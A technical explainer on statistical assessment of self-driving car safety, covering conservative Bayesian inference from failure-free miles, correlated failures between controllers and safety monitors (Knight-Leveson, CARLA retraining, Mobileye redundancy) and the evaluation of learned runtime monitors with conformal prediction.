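An assessor who starts out undecided needs almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence. An assessor who starts at 90% needs only a quarter of that, because the driving only has to reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. One who starts at 95% needs no driving, so a regulator should look very closely at where the prior confidence comes from.

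Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that prior confidence in a system's safety could come largely from a simple, conventionally verified monitor, supported by the record of similar systems and by failure-free simulation. They admit that justifying a prior strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars remains an open problem.

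The method is more practical for the monitor's own target, which is less extreme. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor misses no more than 1 demand in 10,000, and wants to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The same formula requires about 830 handled demands, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. In the earlier example, that reduces the distance from 300 million miles to 83 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the assessor would need about 5,700 demands, or 570 million miles.

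Failure-free driving can never support a claim stricter than the goal *ε*, because the assessor has stated no belief about how much safer than *ε* the car might be. The worst case also depends on the question, since the beliefs that give the lowest confidence that the failure rate is within a limit differ from those that give the highest average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who confuses the two will get an optimistic answer while believing it to be cautious.

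### After one failure

If one death occurs during the test, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, so the required distance rises by a little more than half. With the conservative method it rises far more. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, with one death and a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion miles, and one who began with 90% confidence in the goal would need 3.88 billion. The table applies the same formulas to the human rate.

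| Starting belief | Miles needed with no death | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% confident in the goal | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 10% confident in the goal | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

After a death, the confident assessor goes from needing the least driving to needing well over three times as much as the assessor with no preference. This happens because, in the worst case, a car that meets its goal is at the floor, meaning it is as safe as any car could possibly be. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is very strong evidence for the other possibility, that the car is slightly worse than a human driver.

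The result is therefore sensitive to the floor, which few people would think to argue about. If the assessor raises it from one death per million billion miles to one per 100 billion miles, the 1.6 billion miles in the table falls to about 710 million. Historical statistics on burst tyres and failed engines might help the assessor choose between these floors, but the assessor would have to choose before the death occurs.

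If a monitor misses once, the number of demands required under the ordinary rule rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. If the makers correct the fault, the count starts again.

### Demands that resemble each other

All these calculations assume the trials are independent. Suppose a monitor's demands come in groups of 50, such as pedestrians stepping out on the same dark, wet street on one evening, and the monitor either handles the whole group or misses all of it. A record of 3,000 handled demands then contains only 60 independent trials. It supports a miss probability below about 1 in 20, whereas 3,000 independent trials would support one below about 1 in 1,000.

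An assessor rarely knows how strongly demands are linked. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor state how much they doubt that tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a test fails when the one before it failed. These are equal if the tests are independent, but if the second is higher, both failures and successes cluster.

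In the extreme case, every later test has the same result as the first, so it adds no information. If a system fails on slightly more than 1 demand in 10,000, its chance of passing every test is then just under 99.99%, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that successes cluster. At first, the assessors' confidence in the system grew about as fast as if they had assumed independence. As more failure-free tests came in, it peaked and then fell towards zero, because a very long clean record seemed more likely to come from a bad test than a good system. The demands might all have been easy, or the test equipment might not have been registering failures.

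This decline is a worst case, in which all the assessor's doubt falls on the most extreme clustering combined with a failure probability above the limit. It would be odd to reject a monitor for passing too many tests, so a sensible assessor whose confidence had peaked would inspect the tests, for example by feeding in a deliberately broken monitor to see whether the equipment detects the fault. Salako and Zhao likewise advise looking for other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations. The opposite suspicion, that failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference to the confidence an assessor can draw from a failure-free record.

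*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor's protection system has no faults at all. Failure-free tests can then never reduce confidence, because a fault-free system would also pass every one of them. But if the assessor has a 5% suspicion of clustering, the paper's formula limits confidence to about 93%. Confidence could reach 95% only if that suspicion were below about 3.7%, however many tests the system passed.

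A few isolated failures can remove this ceiling. A failure followed by many successes shows that the first result did not determine the rest, so the later successes count as evidence again. However, the test must be much longer, and a failure would disprove perfection.

### New software and new roads

A driverless car must drive 69 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver, and it rarely goes that far without being updated. Discarding its record after every update seems wasteful, but carrying the whole record over assumes that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor how confident they are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In their example, the old version has driven the full 69 million miles without a death.

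| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor has a 1% doubt that the update is no worse than the old version, the new version needs more than a quarter as many miles as the old one's original test. With a 20% doubt, it needs more than twice as many. The second figure is so high because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its goal, but has stated only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse. An assessor with direct reasons to trust the new version's design could use those instead.

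Companies' cars usually improve, so a company could use the trend in past failures to forecast the next one. Zhao and colleagues did this with 51 months of data on Waymo's test cars, covering 528 disengagements, or times when a human driver took over. In the best models, the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. The latest update may have made the car much worse, and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

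Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car recognises a danger that passes without harm. As a car improves, its driver may pay less attention and intervene less often when needed. A falling rate of disengagements could then partly reflect worse supervision.

The figures in the last table also apply to a car that moves to a new city, if confidence in the update is replaced by confidence that the new city is no more dangerous. A monitor's miss rate depends on the mix of demands it faces. The Munich monitor was far better with braking cars ahead than with crossing pedestrians, and would have about a one in five chance of handling 3,000 braking cars without a miss. A claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 demands, based on that record, would be true on a road where every demand was a braking car, but badly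 wrong on a street where pedestrians often cross suddenly. Retraining the controller can also change the mix, even if the monitor and the route stay the same.

### Building confidence in stages

A company that cannot prove an extremely low accident rate before it starts operating could try to prove a weaker claim. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) ask how likely the fleet is to have no mishap over a limited period in the near future, rather than what its long-run accident rate is. A small fleet operates first. If it has no mishaps, its record justifies some further operation, which adds to the record and justifies more.

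The assessor needs only one prior belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If this is 90%, then after any period without a mishap, there is at least a 94% chance that the system will get through five times as much further operation without one. The 94% figure assumes the worst case, in which any dangerous faults the system has had a 70% chance of causing no mishap so far and have about an 83% chance of causing one in the next stage.

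A monitor that had handled 600 demands would thus have at least a 94% chance of handling the next 3,000. Without the prior belief, 600 demands support only a miss probability below 1 in 200, which could mean 15 misses in the next 3,000. The allowance shrinks quickly as the prior belief weakens. Bishop and colleagues give these figures for an assessor who requires about 95% confidence at each stage:

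| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Further operation allowed, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.04 |

If mishap-free operation covers five times as much future operation, two months without a mishap would cover the remaining ten months of a one-year trial with a constant fleet. A growing fleet reaches that limit sooner because it accumulates operating time faster. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, one year of operation covers only about the next year and a half. If the company doubles production after five years, those five years cover the next 5.8 years instead of the next 7.2.

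Strigini points out that the allowance can support exponential growth in operation. One vehicle-year without a mishap permits five more, and the resulting six permit another 30. The total risk stays limited because an assessor who is 90% sure that the system has no dangerous faults accepts at most a 10% chance that a design fault will ever cause a mishap.

That depends on the 90% being right, and Bishop and colleagues do not think it would be for a car sold to millions and driven on all kinds of roads. They find it more plausible for machines such as a self-driving factory crane, whose monitor may only have to detect fixed obstacles and brake. For ordinary cars, they suggest replacing perfection with a very low failure rate, which would initially justify only short periods of operation. The vehicle and how it operates must also stay the same, or the company must show that any changes are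 improvements.

The main weakness is that one mishap destroys all the confidence the fleet has built up. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable when the mishap comes early. If a car should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, something is probably wrong. But even a car that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. The method cannot distinguish such a car from a dangerous one that was lucky until its first accident.

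It also limits only the chance of a first mishap, not the harm that follows. A flaw that stays hidden through the early stages will appear when many more cars are on the road, and further accidents may happen before the company can find the cause and stop the fleet.

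## Experiments on whether monitor and controller fail together

Simulation can test a monitor on thousands of demands in a day, so makers have a strong incentive to test the controller and the monitor separately and multiply the results. They could then support a claim of fewer than one missed demand per 100 million miles with 300,000 miles of road testing and 3,000 simulated demands, instead of 300 million miles of driving.

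The shortcut works only if the simulated demands match the situations where this controller fails. If heavy rain degrades both the controller's cameras and the monitor's lidar, the monitor will do worse on the road than it did in the test. Researchers began studying this problem in the 1980s, using separately written programs that did the same job.

### Why separate development does not make failures independent

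Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who all write a program for the same task. For each demand *x*, *θ*(*x*) is the share of their programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the demand is. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a known demand is *θ*(*x*)², just as independence requires. But nobody knows which demand will come next. Averaged over all demands, the chance is

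P(both fail) = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

E[*θ*] is the average difficulty, and its square is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance, Var(*θ*), measures how much the difficulty differs between demands. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally hard. Two programs can therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their developers never communicated.

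Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with a task that has only five possible demands.

| Demand | How often it occurs | Share of programs that fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

An average program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 30,000 demands. They fail together about once in 270 demands, which is 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the demand was probably number 3 or 4.

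A monitor and a controller differ more than two programs written for the same job do, since they usually have different sensors and methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to such cases in 1989 by giving each method its own difficulty function. The variance is then replaced by the covariance between the two functions, as in the formula for two merely reliable systems. This covariance is negative if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two systems could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation in data from one experiment, though they call the case rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

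The five demands show why a negative covariance is hard to achieve. Suppose a second program fails only on demands 2 and 5 and always handles demands 3 and 4, where the first kind of program fails most often. The two would still fail together about once in 4,000 demands, whereas independence predicts once in 115,000. Both always succeed on demand 1, which makes up 99% of the total, so all their failures fall within the remaining 1%. Most driving is easy for both a controller and a monitor, which suggests that their failures will also cluster.

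### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately from one specification to write 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

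Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, while independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so in about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed in every one of those cases. If the two had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

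About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

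The experiment can show only so much about industrial software, because most of the programmers had worked professionally for less than a year and their programs had at most about 1,000 lines. But Knight and Leveson note that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. They also accept that the result may not extend to other tasks.

Using more than one program still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the same failure rates would have given an improvement of about 600 times. Some groups were also less reliable than some single programs, so an average gain is weak evidence about a particular system.

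An experiment from 1985 was closer to a monitored vehicle. The main program ran alone, a check looked for errors in its output, and a second program took over if the check found any. Professional programmers built the system to commercial standards, and it kept about 70% of the main program's failures from becoming failures of the whole system.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because language models can now write programs cheaply. Several versions from the same model might well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, so the new experiments will also need to count coincident failures.

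### A better controller and a less effective monitor

In all of this work, the programs stayed the same during the test. But a car's controller changes whenever its makers retrain it, and Terrosi and colleagues wanted to know how retraining the controller affects a monitor that stays the same. They had found no earlier study of this question.

The researchers used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The car's neural network learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. They saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and paired each version with the same lidar braking monitor.

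Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, one for every combination of 150 routes through the town, each from a different starting point, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

For a fair comparison, the monitor had to face exactly the hazards that the controller had created. The researchers therefore recorded each controller's actions as it drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, then replayed the drive with the monitor running. The monitor could raise an alarm at any time, but its brake command took effect only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, a false alarm early in the drive could have slowed the car and kept it from ever meeting the hazard. The researchers counted an intervention as successful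 if the car avoided the crash in the replay.

C5 was the safest of the five controllers, and C2 was the next safest in most conditions. This table compares them, with crashes given per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| **Twice the pedestrians** | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
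| **Twice the vehicles** | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| **Twice both** | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the extra training made the controller safer and the monitor less effective. The monitor still prevented more than half of C5's crashes, but the drop in the share it prevented cancelled the controller's improvement. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did.

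If engineers had measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and reused the figure for C5, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The simulated car had 0.174, so their prediction would have been 39% too low.

The fall in coverage is too large to be chance, but the rise in the whole car's crash rate is less certain. The paper gives no margins of error. Each controller could have at most 600 crashes at each level of traffic, and by a rough calculation the 18% difference, taken alone, could be chance, as the slight rise in default traffic certainly could. But the crash rate rose at all four levels, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall result.

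### Where the lost coverage went

Coverage is an average over the hazards that a controller creates, so it can fall even if the monitor hasn't changed. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes into stopped cars but only 30% of crashes with crossing cyclists. The table shows three versions of a hypothetical controller.

| Per million km | Original controller | Fewer stopped-car crashes | Fewer stopped-car crashes, more cyclist crashes |
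|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopped-car crashes without monitor** | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| **Cyclist crashes without monitor** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Coverage** | 78% | 50% | 42% |
| **Crashes with monitor** | 22 | 15 | 29 |

In the middle column, coverage drops sharply because the controller now avoids crashes that the monitor used to prevent. The car is safer, so the low coverage is not a concern. The last column is the dangerous case, because although the controller on its own crashes half as often as the original, it causes more of the crashes that the monitor cannot prevent.

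The results in CARLA suggest that C5 created more hazards than C2 of the kinds that the monitor could not stop. If C5 had created fewer hazards of every kind, the car with the monitor would have become safer. The paper does not break down the crashes by type, so it is unclear which hazards the monitor could not stop.

The experiment has several limits, most of which Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge. The controller was very immature: even C5, driving without the monitor in default traffic, crashed about every 3.5 kilometres. A controller that already avoids ordinary crashes may change differently as it improves. The study also followed only one course of training and tested one monitor, in an early version of CARLA with a simplified lidar.

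The simulation also left out accidents caused by the monitor, such as rear-end collisions after needless braking. This omission matters because false alarms were common. With C5 in default traffic, the false-alarm rate was 0.6%. If that is a share of the simulator's tenth-of-a-second steps, as the description suggests, the monitor raised a false alarm about every 17 seconds on average. A usable monitor would have to be much less sensitive, which would probably lower its coverage.

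Terrosi and colleagues set out to show that improving a controller can make a monitored car less safe, and that a safety case cannot simply assume otherwise. They do not offer their figures as estimates for real cars, and how often this happens remains unknown. They also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. That seems plausible, since the controller would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor already catches.

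A similar trade-off can arise without machine learning. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* is a theoretical study of debugging several versions of a program. Debugging makes each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions less diverse, which reduces the benefit of having more than one.

### What a software update does to the claim

Since coverage depends on the controller, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component. A company that updates its cars every few weeks would have to repeat the assessment each time.

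Engineers could avoid some of this by relying only on the monitor's coverage for the hazard it handles worst. In the invented example, that is 30%, which would remain a safe assumption however the mix of stopped cars and cyclists changed. But they would then underestimate the monitor's benefit with the original controller, predicting 70 crashes per million kilometres instead of 22. An update could also create a new kind of hazard for which nobody has measured the coverage.

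A claim that the monitor is perfect, if true, does not have this weakness. A perfect monitor's difficulty function is zero everywhere, so its covariance with any controller's difficulty function is also zero. A new controller may create a completely different mix of demands, but the monitor will still handle all of them correctly. An assessor can therefore keep the same probability of imperfection (pnp) after a controller update, although the product bound also requires a new estimate of how often the controller fails.

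This advantage applies only to the task the monitor performs perfectly. For example, a proof that the Munich monitor brakes after two scans of an object in the stopping zone would still hold after any retraining of the controller. But if the new controller drives closer to parked vans, pedestrians may more often appear too late for two scans and a full stop. The monitor would still be perfect in the narrow sense, but it would prevent a smaller share of accidents. An update could also take the car outside the environment that the claim covers, for example by making it drive faster.

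The monitor in CARLA could not have benefited from any of this, because it was not perfect at preventing crashes. In nearly every test, it failed to prevent at least a quarter of them.

### Mobileye's independent subsystems

Multiplying failure rates is central to the safety argument of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The company multiplies the rates for two or three complete ways of sensing the road, not for a controller and a monitor, but its argument also assumes that the failures are independent.

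*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, which is what 3.3 million American drivers cover in a year. The paper instead proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most *p*, and raises a false alarm with probability at most *p*, then

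P(the vote is wrong) ≤ 6*cp*²

The vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake. The 6 comes from multiplying the three pairs of subsystems by the two kinds of mistake. The factor *c* allows for some dependence by limiting how many times more often two subsystems fail together than independent ones would. If *c* is 1, each subsystem can make each kind of mistake as often as about once in 77,000 hours, so the paper estimates that each subsystem needs around 100,000 hours of testing instead of a billion.

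The result then depends entirely on *c*, but the paper gives no measured value for it. The equivalent figure is 110 in the example with five demands and more than 1,000 for the two student programs that shared 323 failures.

The paper argues from physics that *c* should be small. Radar works well in bad weather, but metal objects can cause it to make errors. Cameras handle metal objects better but bad weather worse. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss an object, whereas lidar may detect one that isn't there because water in the air reflects its laser. The calculation treats misses and false alarms separately, so these would not count as the same mistake.

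This is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures than two cameras would have, but the calculation holds only if shared failures are extremely rare. Suppose each subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours, and 1% of those failures have a cause that affects both subsystems in a pair. The pair then fails together once in 10 million hours instead of once in 10 billion, so *c* is 1,000 even though 99% of the failures are unrelated.

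Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions but found it hard to believe that lidar and radar would fail independently. An article carried by MacSurfer quotes him as wanting someone to show that the assumptions are true.

Mobileye's later design avoids part of this objection by putting lidar and radar in one subsystem and cameras in the other. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes testing each subsystem in its own fleet of cars. The company expects to need tens of thousands of hours of data for validation instead of millions, including after updates. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

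Separate fleets are good evidence that each subsystem can drive without the other's sensors. They cannot show how often both would fail in the same place, because no car in either fleet carries both subsystems. The subsystems also share parts in the finished car, including the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules that both apply to their view of the road, so a wrong assumption in those rules about how hard other cars brake would affect both. Such failures belong in *M1*, the term that multiplication does not reduce.

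Mobileye describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. That holds only if the subsystems' misses are independent and the car reacts to an object that either one detects. But then the car also reacts to every false detection by either one, so their false alarms add up. The three-way vote in the 2017 paper reduced both misses and false alarms.

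In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), who worked at Intel, assumes that each subsystem in the two-subsystem design has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, which Weast calls 10,000 times safer than a human driver. But Weast also states that human drivers cause an injury accident every 50,000 hours, so the correct ratio would be 2,000.

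A more basic problem is that the result depends on the unit of time. Multiplying two hourly probabilities gives the chance that both subsystems fail during the same hour. If Weast had used minutes, the same failure rates would have given one joint failure in 6 billion hours. The calculation needs to include how long a failure lasts. If a camera loses an object for a tenth of a second, that failure rarely overlaps with a lidar failure, but a camera with mud on its lens may be unreliable for the rest of the trip.

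Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how closely the errors of different neural networks coincide. They calculated that two independent networks could reduce the test data needed for a safety claim by a factor of about 28,700, even under their most favourable assumptions about the size of the task. They then trained networks to classify small images, varying the training data, design and starting values. The errors of even the most different networks correlated at close to 0.60.

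If errors are rare and have a correlation of 0.60, the second network fails in about 60% of the cases in which the first one does, so adding it would prevent only about 40% of failures. Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but each network then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data.

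The experiments show that training networks separately is not enough to make them independent, and that engineers have to measure the dependence between real sensors. They don't show that Mobileye's subsystems fail together 60% of the time, because they used small academic image sets, and different views of a digit are much more alike than a camera image and a radar echo.

Measuring how often both subsystems fail together takes most of the driving that multiplying their separate failure rates was supposed to avoid. Weast's goal is one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures are rarer than that, cars carrying both subsystems would have to drive 30 million hours without a joint failure. Mobileye has billions of miles of data from customers' driver-assistance systems, but most of those cars presumably have no lidar, so it can use the data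 to find camera failures but not joint ones. Butler and Finelli likewise argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at extreme levels of reliability, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

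## Benchmarks of monitors that are themselves learned

Many monitors for cameras and robot arms are neural networks or other statistical models trained on examples. As Bensalem and colleagues argued, nobody is likely to show that such a monitor is perfect, so its makers have to measure how often it fails. They usually do this on a benchmark, a fixed collection of images, drives or robot runs with known outcomes.

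### Why engineers train monitors

A conventional monitor checks a measurable quantity against a threshold. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* why a suitable quantity and threshold are hard to find when a network interprets images. There is no simple way to find a runway in a photograph and check the network's answer against it, and a rule about the network's internal values would mean nothing to a safety engineer. Developers therefore train monitors to recognise the inputs, internal values or outputs that tend to accompany mistakes.

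Robot arms raise a further problem because nobody can write a separate safety rule for every task a user might think of. A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. Its developers want it to handle tasks it wasn't trained on, but *SAFE* (2025) reports that most of these models succeeded at such tasks only 30% to 60% of the time.

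Sudden changes of plan are not a dependable warning either. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), many learned robot policies choose among several good ways to do a task, so their movements can vary greatly from one moment to the next. The monitor it describes, Sentinel, checks whether successive plans are statistically consistent. Sentinel also uses a second model to judge from video whether the task is progressing, which can reveal a robot that is consistently doing the wrong thing.

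### Unfamiliar inputs and predicted errors

Networks tend to do well on inputs like those in their training data and worse on others, so an out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input differs too much from that data. Dario and colleagues built a very simple detector that measures the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges in every training image, and fits a curve to the distribution of each measurement. In operation, it rejects any image with a value in the extreme tails of any of these curves. More elaborate detectors apply the same idea to the values inside the network.

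An error predictor learns from both successes and failures. The one in *SAFE* is a small network of one or two layers that computes a failure score from the values in the last layer of the robot's own network before each movement. Training raises the score at every step of a failed run and lowers it at every step of a successful one.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) object in *FailureSpot* that this labelling treats the whole of a failed run as failure, even if the robot was working normally until it dropped a pot halfway through. They first train the detector on rough signs of trouble, such as plans that contradict each other or movements that almost stop. They then pick the runs the detector is least certain about and mark by hand when each one went wrong.

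An error predictor that uses the controller's internal values also depends on the controller's cameras. If dirt on a lens hides a pedestrian from the controller, those values may contain no trace of the pedestrian. Such a monitor can be useful, but an assessor has to expect common-cause failures.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the robot stops. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from a set of calibration runs. *SAFE* uses a version for scores that change during a run, and Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, build on it. In simplified form, it works like this:

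1. Use some successful runs to find the average score *μ*ₜ at each moment *t*.
2. For each of *n* other successful runs, find the furthest that its score *s*ₜ ever rises above this average.
3. Sort these *n* values and let *q* be the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable rate of false alarms.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when the score exceeds *μ*ₜ + *q*.

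The guarantee is

P(*s*ₜ ≤ *μ*ₜ + *q* at every moment *t*, given that the run succeeds) ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that a new successful run is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the *n* calibration runs. With 19 runs and an *α* of 5%, *q* is the largest of the 19 values, and the new run's value has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it.

The guarantee does not limit missed detections. A detector whose score was always zero would satisfy it and miss every failure. Developers could instead calibrate a threshold on failed runs, but that would limit misses only for failures like the ones they had collected.

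The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over tasks. A robot that does ten tasks equally often could have no false alarms on nine of them and a 50% rate on the tenth. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets too, so the rate with any particular set can be higher. With 19 calibration runs, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

Small calibration sets limit how low a false-alarm rate makers can guarantee. For one real robot, Rajaprakash and colleagues had 14 successful calibration runs under ordinary conditions, so the lowest rate they could guarantee with their method was 1 in 15. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 1,000 would require at least 999 successful runs.

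Exchangeability fails when the robot meets conditions that the calibration runs did not include, such as a cluttered table or a reworded instruction. Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with deliberate changes of this kind to the training and calibration data. They found that this improved detection, but they acknowledge that it does not restore the formal guarantee.

### Measuring what a monitor contributes

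The detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that do. Both rise as the alarm threshold falls. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. But the area also includes thresholds that no car could use, such as one that rejects half of all harmless frames.

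Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of the monitor's effect on the system. *S* is a score for safety and *M* a score for progress with the mission, and each measure is an average over the operational design domain:

- safety gain = *S* with the monitor − *S* without it
- residual hazard = *S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor
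- availability cost = *M* without the monitor − *M* with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest case, every wrong answer is equally dangerous and rejecting it removes the danger. Suppose a network is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and the monitor rejects five of those 20 and ten that the network got right. The safety gain is then 0.05, the residual hazard 0.15 and the availability cost 0.10.

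### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = *Ω*(*x*)}

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's answer and *Ω*(*x*) is the correct one. An ideal monitor would reject exactly the inputs outside this set. Retraining the network changes its scope, and therefore the ideal monitor, even if the road and the cameras stay the same.

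Whether an input is unfamiliar only roughly predicts whether a network will fail on it. A network may correctly process a kind of image it has never seen and fail on a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network whose settings produce the best overall score but leave it unable to recognise one traffic sign. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors measure the network's uncertainty, or how far its internal values lie from the usual ones, rather than unfamiliarity itself, and that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch.

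Dario and colleagues tested the difference on a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It got 20.2% of the test images wrong by a strict standard. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was in a normal position and attitude for landing. Another was the detector of unfamiliar images. A third learned the range of the network's internal values when its answers were correct, and rejected answers whose values fell outside that range. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

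| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position and attitude** | 0.046 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 23% |
| **Unfamiliar images** | 0.041 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 20% |
| **Unusual internal values** | 0.040 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 20% |
| **All three together** | 0.097 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of errors. The detector of unfamiliar images rejected 19.1% of images and caught 20% of errors, so it was hardly better than chance. The monitor of internal values caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection of the same number of images would have. Together, the three monitors caught almost half the errors but rejected two in five images. Dario and colleagues conclude that losing this much availability is unacceptable in a safety-critical system.

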